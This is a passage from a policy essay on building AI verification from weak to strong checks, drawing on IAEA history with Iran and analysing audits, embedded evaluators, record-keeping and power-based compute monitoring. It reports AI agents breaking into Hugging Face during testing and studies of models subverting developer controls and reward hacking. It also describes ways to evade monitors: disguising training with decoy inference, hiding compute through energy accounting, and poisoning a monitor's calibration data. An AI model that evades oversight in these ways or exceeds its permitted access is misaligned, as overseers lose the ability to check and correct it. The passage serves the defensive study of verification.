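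Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections. Inspectors returned to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to remarks by Grossi in *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, a report by the Iranian news agency IMNA. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* recounts that in November the Board passed a resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran formally declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to implement it at the bombed sites, so the resolution may have been more the occasion for ending it than the cause.

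A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end it. The text, printed in Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026), mentions the IAEA's inspectors only once, to say that they would supervise the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium under arrangements the two governments would settle later. The memorandum contains no general right of inspection. It also lists the IAEA Board's resolutions among the measures the United States would help to end as part of a final deal, which made the agency's formal findings part of the bargaining.

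Grossi said the deal required access for inspectors, but Tehran replied that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. No final agreement followed, and fighting resumed in July. Arab News' *Pakistan-brokered deadline for US-Iran peace deal expires with talks stalled* reported on 17 August that the 60 days allowed for negotiation were ending without a confirmed extension. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

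By late November 2026, IAEA inspectors had not returned to Iran's bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, a Russian-built reactor that runs on Russian fuel. In practice, though not in law, the IAEA's coverage was again similar to that of the 1960s, when it inspected little besides reactors provided by foreign suppliers.

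Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, just over ten times the agency's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of the enriched uranium remain at one site but cannot check this. In a report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material.

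The same report proposed "incremental steps" that could restore normal inspections and build confidence for a wider agreement. The IAEA is hoping that small steps will lead to larger ones in very unfavourable circumstances. Iran has responded by setting political conditions. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would get no access until the war had definitively ended, and suggested that the agency probably wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Two weeks later Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked facilities unless it condemned the strikes, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

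The suspicion about American weapons may be a pretext, but an inspector's account of what survives in a bombed tunnel could help an attacker bomb it again. Iran also reduced access after critical votes by the Board in 2006 and 2022, and in 2022 it took down some of the agency's cameras. When an inspectorate that depends on consent reports a breach, it may lose the means to find the next one. AI developers who can withdraw from inspections could react the same way to a bad report.

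### What selection does to the evidence

Governments decide which agreements to make and which inspectors to admit, and this alone can make weak checks look useful. Suppose that 40 percent of cases have favourable politics. Governments start weak checks in 80 percent of the favourable cases and 30 percent of the others. Strong verification follows in 70 percent of favourable cases and 10 percent of unfavourable ones, whether or not a weak check came first. The early checks therefore have no effect at all. Yet

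- among cases with an early check, strong verification follows in about 48 percent;
- among cases without one, it follows in about 20 percent.

Political conditions that make both early checks and success more likely account for the whole gap in success rates between cases with and without early checks. A historian who counted the cases without considering those conditions would find that early checks more than double the success rate.

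The choice of cases creates a further bias. Lists of arms control agreements, including Uppsala's list of 31, contain agreements that governments concluded and mostly omit failed negotiations and modest schemes that faded before anyone wrote a treaty. The IAEA also attracts attention as a model for AI partly because it survived and grew. If similar agencies had begun weak and stayed weak, few people would now propose copying them.

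Selection can also hide a real effect. Governments may set up early checks where they expect trouble and skip them with friendly states. Early checks would then be concentrated in the harder cases and would look less effective than they were.

More careful counting would not solve the problem soon. Suppose a weaker predecessor raised the chance of strong verification from 40 to 70 percent, a large effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 40 independent agreements with a predecessor and 40 without. The Uppsala set has 31 altogether, many of them between the same two countries.

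Negotiators could reuse methods and text from earlier agreements. American and Russian negotiators needed about nine years, with interruptions, to reach START I, and about one year to reach New START, whose inspections simplified the earlier system. The improvement in relations in 2009 explains why they negotiated at all. Existing methods probably helped them finish so quickly, although New START also required smaller changes. The negotiators with Iran in 2015 had a protocol text that other governments had finished 18 years earlier. In both cases the earlier regime seems to have saved time once governments wanted an agreement, but it did not make them want one or keep the inspectors in place afterwards.

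## Which AI procedures can be checked now, and what the checks would leave behind

Governments that want to inspect AI developers have less to reuse than the negotiators of New START and the 2015 Iran deal had. As of late 2026, outsiders check AI safety procedures mostly through private audits and through pilot schemes in which assessors work inside the companies. Both train people and produce methods, but they depend on contracts and promises, so they give governments few rights and may leave few records.

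### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could miss | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; the company's written statements about training | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any concealment | Now |
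| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of a model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | 2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any system, decision or person the auditors choose | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
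| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, meaning systems within a year of the most capable, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for reaching those levels assume that heavy investment begins soon. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

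At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described, and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses. These checks could establish fairly well that a developer ran the required tests on the model it released, provided the company was not actively deceiving the auditors.

The higher levels mainly protect against deception. They would make checks deeper and wider, but not more direct. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques as one of the uncertainties that would remain even at AAL-3. They think governments may eventually need AAL-4 to verify cooperation between the United States and China.

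Their design does address the entrenchment view's worry about false assurance. They want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the model or its safeguards change, so that officials cannot rely on an old clean report. They also propose a scheme to accredit auditors and a body to oversee them, which a later treaty could take over. Tools for protecting secrets are less advanced. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an outsider evaluate a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

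### Assessors inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

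On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, normally, the models' architecture, because METR may also work for competitors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that the cuts went too far.

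A month later OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four outside organisations.

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can bring such behaviour out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
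- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Transluce's review matters most for the fifth premise of the build-up argument, that early checks help people learn which tests detect danger. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it plans to examine how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Inspectors who confirm only that a company ran its tests would never check this. Six weeks is very short for such a review, and Transluce may have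 few known cases of deception to compare the tests with. But the pilot shows that assessors can start examining whether tests work as soon as a company lets them in.

The pilots will probably leave behind experienced people and working rules for secure offices, disputes and publication. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a rule that Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. A government inspectorate could copy a rule like that.

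The evidence will be harder to pass on. METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. That restriction is reasonable in exchange for deep access, but it means that a later inspectorate could hire the assessors without getting the evidence they saw.

### Promises that change

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive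 conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The build-up view also predicts deeper access, and the next round of contracts will be a small test of that prediction. Modest access will have widened if assessors can then choose whom to interview and can read internal messages. If other companies adopt OpenAI's restrictions as the standard, that will support the entrenchment view.

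Outsiders saw Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety policy as a weakening, and the company later went further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Eight months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any outsider seems to have had before. Anthropic thus weakened one commitment and strengthened another, both by choice.

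Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A law could guarantee access and resources, but making a company act on a finding would be harder unless a regulator could block a release.

### What governments can require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several American AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented its November assessments partly as a way to follow the accord. The accord therefore seems to have created some demand for assessors, but it gives no government the right to enter a laboratory.

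The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model through an interface or the source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and they apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU. Such a company generally has to appoint a representative there, who must keep the model's technical documentation, but not a copy of the model, available to regulators for ten years. Krawec mentions the EU's code of practice, which gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

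Illinois is due to begin audits in 2028. A state's audits may train auditors and accustom companies to keeping evidence, but they would not give a foreign government any right to the results.

In September the American government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Officials can use such a channel to warn each other without letting anyone inspect a developer. But it connects the two countries whose agreement matters most, and it might leave useful contacts between them.

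The table sets out what a stronger regime could inherit from each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Right of access | People and tools | Records | Across borders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private audits | By contract | Auditors and repeatable methods | Whatever the contract requires | Only if a company agrees |
| Assessors inside companies | By contract, for a set period or while the company consents | Experienced assessors; secure working arrangements | Public reports; little of the underlying evidence | Foreign governments can read the reports |
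| White House accord | None | More demand for auditors | Left to each company | American companies |
| EU AI Act | In law | Expert staff at the Commission | Technical documentation | Yes, for models offered in the EU |
| US–China dialogue | None | Contacts between officials | Perhaps incident reports | Yes |

The EU's law comes closest to the IAEA's position in the 1960s, because it gives a standing body a legal right to inspect. But China and the United States would have no say in how the Commission used that right, so neither has much reason to accept its findings about the other's companies.

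### Nuclear tools that could work for AI

Krawec examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each for AI models and for computing power. She judges how technically and politically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

1. The IAEA's database of published information is the most feasible. Software collects news, scientific articles and company announcements twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard the entries. Researchers could build a public version for AI without anyone's consent.
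2. Voluntary reports, in which states tell the IAEA more than they must, are moderately feasible. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing a model's abilities, risks and test results. They could add incidents, known misuse and the results of attempts to break their safeguards.
3. An inventory list, in which a plant itemises all its nuclear material, is the least feasible for now. For AI it would list the chips and other hardware in each data centre. Krawec rates it low because a central body would need the power to demand it.

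These ratings are almost the reverse of the order in which the IAEA adopted the tools. The IAEA started with inventories and began to use published information systematically only after the failure in Iraq. AI researchers could start with published information and voluntary reports, but they have no authority to collect inventories. AI verification might therefore develop in a different order, and researchers might get an early sense of what companies are hiding while still having a poor account of what those companies hold.

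Krawec's ratings measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. A database of company announcements would catch contradictions and leaks, but it could not show that a company tested the right model. Krawec recommends combining published information, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements, because the IAEA relies on comparing separate sources.

### Records of computing use

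Compute accounting means tracking what a company's computers do, to check the company's account of their use and detect undisclosed work. It resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.3 million chip-hours in a 730-hour month. The company declares 3.0 million for training and 3.5 million for serving customers, and its logs show 0.6 million of idle time. That leaves 0.2 million chip-hours unaccounted for, less than 3 percent of the total.

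If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the missing time is enough for 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for any run above 10^22 operations, so the missing time could hide a run 72 times that size. As with plutonium at a large plant, a small percentage error can conceal a significant amount.

The figures also come from the company. Inspectors would want a measurement that the company cannot alter, and several researchers have studied whether measuring electrical power could provide one.

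### Telling training from other work by its power use

The most detailed experiment is in Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026). They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a chip widely used for AI. The probe took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

They ran 17 openly available models on the chip, using each for inference (answering prompts) and for three kinds of training. They also ran 25 other tasks, including leaving the chip idle, for a total of 930 recordings. A program then learned to decide whether a recording showed AI work and, if so, whether it was training or inference. It classified 97 percent of recordings correctly when tested on models it had not learned from. Training stands out largely because the chip is quieter while it updates the model's weights,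 and that step has its own frequency pattern.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training in four disguises. To imitate an inspector facing a new disguise, they let the program learn from three and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. The hardest one to detect updates only a small part of the model and surrounds the updates with decoy inference. The program detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so it might do less well against a new one. The disguises reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

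The experiment covered a single chip, and inspectors would need physical access and probably a continuous presence. A power meter for a whole data centre would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the building's power use, which rises and falls about once a second as chips training together alternate between computing and exchanging results. In simulations, the method detects at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. An operator that varies the work drastically from one step to the next can hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still catches at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, hiding in this way required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a model equally well. Nobody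 has yet tried the method on measurements from a real data centre.

Inspectors could not monitor a data centre well from outside the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a data centre drawing 10 megawatts is visible to the electricity company but looks like many other large customers, and that an operator can avoid the grid by generating its own power. Monitoring therefore depends on a right of access, which voluntary schemes do not give inspectors.

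### Power says less about how much than about what

A cap on computing requires inspectors to measure the amount of work as well as its type. Power is a poor measure of the amount because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham also worked out how much hidden computing a power reading could miss, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity can be as large as

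*h* × (*r*ₕ − *r*ₗ) / *r*꜀,

where *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*ₕ and *r*ₗ are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and *r*꜀ is the lowest cost of a hidden one. The cheat runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the saved energy on secret work. The secret work must also fit into the time the machine has left.

If *h* is 0.5, *r*꜀ is 1, and a declared operation could use anywhere between 1 and 2 units of energy, the cheat can hide work equal to half the machine's capacity. If inspectors narrow the range to between 1 and 1.1, the cheat can hide only 5 percent. Inspectors could narrow it by rerunning the declared work and measuring its energy use themselves.

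On a real NVIDIA A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that the upper bound on hidden work was 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The bound can exceed 1 because secret work may use a faster number format than the declared work. One schedule they constructed would hide work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. With re-running and the strictest of the other conditions they considered, the bound fell to 0.059. So inspectors can learn much more from a power meter when they can re-run the company's declared work, which requires someone to have kept the model, the software and the data.

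### Recordings from a cooperative period

An early period of cooperation might also leave a library of recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one chip. He built a detector using only recordings of permitted work (inference and idling) and had it flag anything that looked different. It flagged all 188 episodes of AI training that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

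This supports the build-up view, because inspectors who visit while a company is cooperating could record its normal work and use the recordings to detect cheating later. But an operator who plans ahead can spoil these recordings. The monitor sets its alarm level using a second set of recordings of permitted work, about 28 minutes in Kimpson's test. When he mixed 90 seconds of training into that set, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training entirely. It gave no warning of the fault and still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

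Early records are therefore useful only if inspectors control how they are made. The IAEA faced the same difficulty with a state's opening inventory, so it checked North Korea's first declaration against plutonium samples. Harack and colleagues expect that funding verification research now will make later agreements more likely by cutting their cost and easing security fears. The power experiments support at least the first part of that claim, since scientists needed only a few chips and no treaty to start learning which methods fail.

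### One test, two designs

Two ways of checking the same procedure show what a weak check can leave behind. Suppose governments agree on ten safety tests, and in March 2027 a developer runs them on a new model before releasing it.

Under the first design, an executive signs a statement that the company ran all ten tests on the released model and that the model passed. AAL-1 auditors rely partly on similar written statements.

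Under the second design, the executive signs the same statement, and the company stores the model, the test questions, the software that ran them, the full logs and the results. It gives the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of the stored files, a short code computed from their contents that will no longer match if anyone alters them. The agreement lets inspectors re-examine the material on the company's premises for ten years.

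On the day of release, inspectors know almost the same thing under either design. The difference appears later.

| What happens later | With the signed statement | With the stored material |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee says the company tested an earlier, safer version | Inspectors have her word against the company's | Inspectors compare the stored model with the released one |
| Researchers find that one test marked answers wrongly | Nobody can mark the old answers again | Inspectors re-mark the answers in the logs |
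| The model helps someone build a weapon | Inspectors know only that it passed | Inspectors look for warning signs in the logs |
| Researchers invent a better test | They can try it only on models the company still runs and will show them | They run it on every stored model |

A signed statement gives inspectors the company's conclusion but none of the evidence behind it. The fifth premise depends on the last row. Suppose that by 2030 inspectors can examine 50 stored models, of which 40 passed the 2027 tests and 10 failed. A better test finds that 12 are dangerous, including 9 that had passed. The estimated chance that a dangerous model passes the old tests, *q*, is then 9/12, or 75 percent. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 91 percent, but a government would have learned that the old tests were poor. It could learn nothing about *q* from 50 signed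 statements, even if they were all honest.

The calculation works only if the company also stores models that fail. Otherwise, every dangerous model in the store will have passed, and *q* will appear to be 100 percent. The result also depends on the better test being right. If models can hide an ability from both tests, the estimate of *q* will be too low.

If a developer keeps the logs but not the model, inspectors could regrade old answers but couldn't ask new questions, which are likely to matter most.

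### Why developers may resist

Storing old models is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. The bigger worries are theft and lawsuits. A store of old models, some of which failed safety tests, would attract spies and criminals, and its logs could be used in court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents of what it called loss of control. A company's lawyers might well advise against keeping detailed records of such incidents.

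Inspectors may also struggle to use what the company keeps. After the July break-in, outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the agents were often wrong or overconfident. An old model may need old software and chips to run, so the agreement would have to cover those too.

The agreement has to include the inspectors' right to return from the start, because a company might close its store after a model had caused harm, when inspectors most needed to see it. The fingerprint cannot force the company to open the store, but if the company deletes or replaces a file, inspectors can use the fingerprint to show that it did.

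Governments could also exchange fingerprints easily, because a common kind is 64 characters long and shows nothing about the model. The American and Chinese governments could hold fingerprints of each other's stored models years before either would let the other's inspectors in, though each would still doubt whether the other had made the fingerprint from the real model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI computers, using equipment for governments that have no processor they both trust. If that works, each government could begin collecting evidence now and negotiate later over who may examine it.

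## Whether there is enough time: a break-even calculation

Even if weak checks help governments get stronger ones, the stronger checks may come too late. The IAEA took decades to strengthen its inspections, while some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research within about a year. A government deciding whether to start with weak checks has to estimate how long strengthening them would take, how much time is available, and what harm the weak checks could do in the meantime.

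### How long nuclear verification took

Thirty-six years passed between the IAEA's first safeguards document, in 1961, and the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Thirty of those years came before inspectors exposed Iraq's secret programme in 1991, and governments then took 6 years to agree on the Protocol. The Group of Scientific Experts began its work on monitoring nuclear tests in 1976, and the CTBT opened for signature 20 years later.

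These intervals may be too short as a guide for AI, because they end when governments agreed on a text, and the checks themselves came later. They may also be too long, because they include years when nobody was trying to change the rules. Mayhew describes an example of the second problem. States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most reporting and inspection. The standard text of 1974 suspended even the requirement that a state submit a first list of its material, so the IAEA could not check that the state qualified. IAEA staff discussed the problem informally in the 1990s, but the Director General did not put solutions to the Board until May 2005. The Board approved a new text four months later, in September. The flaw had stayed in the standard text for 31 years, and 26 states still had the old text when Mayhew wrote.

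A government in a hurry could therefore probably do better than 36 years. Nobody knows how much better.

### How long AI might allow

The prominent forecast with the earliest dates comes from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

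Their main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, which had about 11 weeks of access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's central estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

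OpenAI's own target is less aggressive. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the goal for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

Surveys of larger groups give much later dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098, and the survey's organisers could not fully explain the gap. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

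| Forecast or target | Milestone | Date | Years from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than the best human AI researchers | 2027 | About 1 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | 1.3 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 16 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI better than top experts at most non-physical work | 2050 | 24 |

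Part of the spread comes from differences between the milestones. There is also some reason to distrust the later dates. Only 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts approached replied, and people at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. The survey's date for machines surpassing people at every task was 2061 in 2016 and has moved 19 years closer since. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had underestimated its speed the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short period to judge by, and the forecasts Todd scored included his own.

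The early dates also change too quickly for a treaty timetable to follow. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group thought its timelines had shortened only slightly. Three months later it made its large jump, after a result that had a probability of less than 4 percent even in its most aggressive model.

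Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Company data suggest that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives lengths more than thirty times greater. His objection also applies to METR's estimate, which measures growth in benchmark scores. But success on real research tasks is rising fast too. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours at 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March.

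In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below one half. He argues, and it seems right, that a plan is bad if it fails under either a short or a long timeline. The calculation below uses deadlines of three and ten years, which lie between the early and late forecasts. If the AI Futures Project is right, even three years is too long.

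### The break-even rule

Let *q*₀ be the chance that governments have an adequate outcome check in time if they do not start with weak checks, and *q*₁ the chance if they do. (Neither is the *q* of earlier sections, the chance that a dangerous model passes its tests.) *V* is the value of having the outcome check in time. *F* is the chance that weak checks mislead officials or displace better checks, *L* the loss if that happens, and *C* the cost of running the weak checks. Starting weak is worthwhile if

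(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*V* > *F*·*L* + *C*.

If *V* is 100, *q*₀ is 0.10, *q*₁ is 0.16, *L* is 30 and *C* is 1, the expected gain is 6. If *F* is 0.15, the expected loss and cost total 5.5, so a government should start with weak checks. If *F* is 0.20, they total 7, so it should not. The break-even value of *F* is one in six.

All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Nobody can estimate *F* to within five percentage points, so the rule can't settle a case as close as this one. It is more useful for showing where people disagree. Supporters of the build-up view think *q*₁ is well above *q*₀. On the politics-first view, the two are nearly equal and a weak start is mostly a disadvantage. People who worry about entrenchment expect a large *F* or *L*. Those who want instruments first would say *q*₀ is higher than 0.10 if governments spend the money on measurement instead.

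The IAEA's eventual success is evidence about *q*₁ but not *q*₀, so the nuclear precedent provides at most half of what we need to estimate the left side.

The design of the weak check also matters. Suppose the agreement required developers to keep tested models and full logs, and this raised *C* to 2 and *q*₁ to 0.20. The gain would then be 10, compared with a combined loss and cost of 8 at *F* = 0.20, so starting weak would be worthwhile even at that value. The rule also leaves out any immediate benefit, such as stopping developers from skipping tests. In the original example, an immediate benefit worth 1 would be enough to break even at *F* = 0.20.

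### What a deadline does to the chances

Suppose that an adequate outcome check has the same chance of arriving in every year, and that the average wait is *m* years. The chance that it arrives within *T* years is

1 − e^(−*T*/*m*).

If the average wait for strong checks is the IAEA's 36 years, a yearly chance of 1/36, the chance of getting them is about 8 percent within three years and 24 percent within ten. If the average wait is the test-ban scientists' 20 years, the chances are about 14 percent and 39 percent.

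If these figures are used for *q*₁, a government still needs an estimate of *q*₀. Suppose the average wait would be 50% longer without a weak start. This is also a guess, and one fairly favorable to the build-up view.

| Average wait with a weak start | Average wait without | Deadline | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Gain when *V* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 years | 54 years | 3 years | 8% | 5% | 2.6 |
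| 36 years | 54 years | 10 years | 24% | 17% | 7.3 |
| 20 years | 30 years | 3 years | 14% | 10% | 4.4 |
| 20 years | 30 years | 10 years | 39% | 28% | 11.0 |

With *L* and *C* as before, the gain has to exceed 5.5 if *F* is 0.15 and 7 if *F* is 0.20. Under either average wait, the gain from a weak start exceeds both thresholds if the deadline is ten years away and neither if it is three. A very long deadline also reduces the gain, because governments would probably get the outcome check with or without the weak start. With average waits of 20 and 30 years, the gain is largest, at about 15, when the deadline is about 24 years away.

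A government that does not know its deadline can average over the possible deadlines. With the shorter waits and *F* at 0.15, a 17 percent chance of having ten years rather than three is enough to justify starting with weak checks. With *F* at 0.20, the chance must be 39 percent.

### Why the nuclear rates are probably too high

Both rates come from efforts that ended in an agreement, so they are biased upwards. The two successes took a combined 56 years, or one per 28 years. The Biological Weapons Convention has gone 54 years without formal inspections. Including it gives two successes in 110 years, or one per 55. At that rate, the chance of success is about 5 percent in three years and 17 percent in ten. Even this estimate is generous, because it counts the CTBT as a success although the treaty is not in force.

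Assuming a constant yearly chance also overstates the chance of meeting a short deadline when progress comes in stages. If governments wait an average of 30 years for a shock and then 6 years for a reform, the average total is still 36 years, but the chance of finishing within three years falls from 8 percent to about 2 percent, and the chance of finishing within ten years falls from 24 percent to about 15 percent.

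There is also a bias in the other direction. Governments felt no urgency through most of those decades, and they might work much faster if they believed they had three years.

### What could shorten the wait

A serious incident could speed up reform. If one has already happened and reform then takes six years on average, the same formula gives a 39 percent chance of success within three years and 81 percent within ten. But an incident does not guarantee reform. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted running an illicit network that traded nuclear weapons technology. Governments responded by setting up Committee 25 at the IAEA in 2005 to strengthen safeguards. It met until 2007 and could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew attributes the failure to anger over slow disarmament and the invasion of Iraq, and to a vague mandate. The committee that wrote the Additional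 Protocol, by contrast, had started with a draft.

Governments would do much better after an AI incident if a draft were already written. The European Commission and the national institutes that test models could prepare one. An existing body can move quickly, as the IAEA's Board did in 2005.

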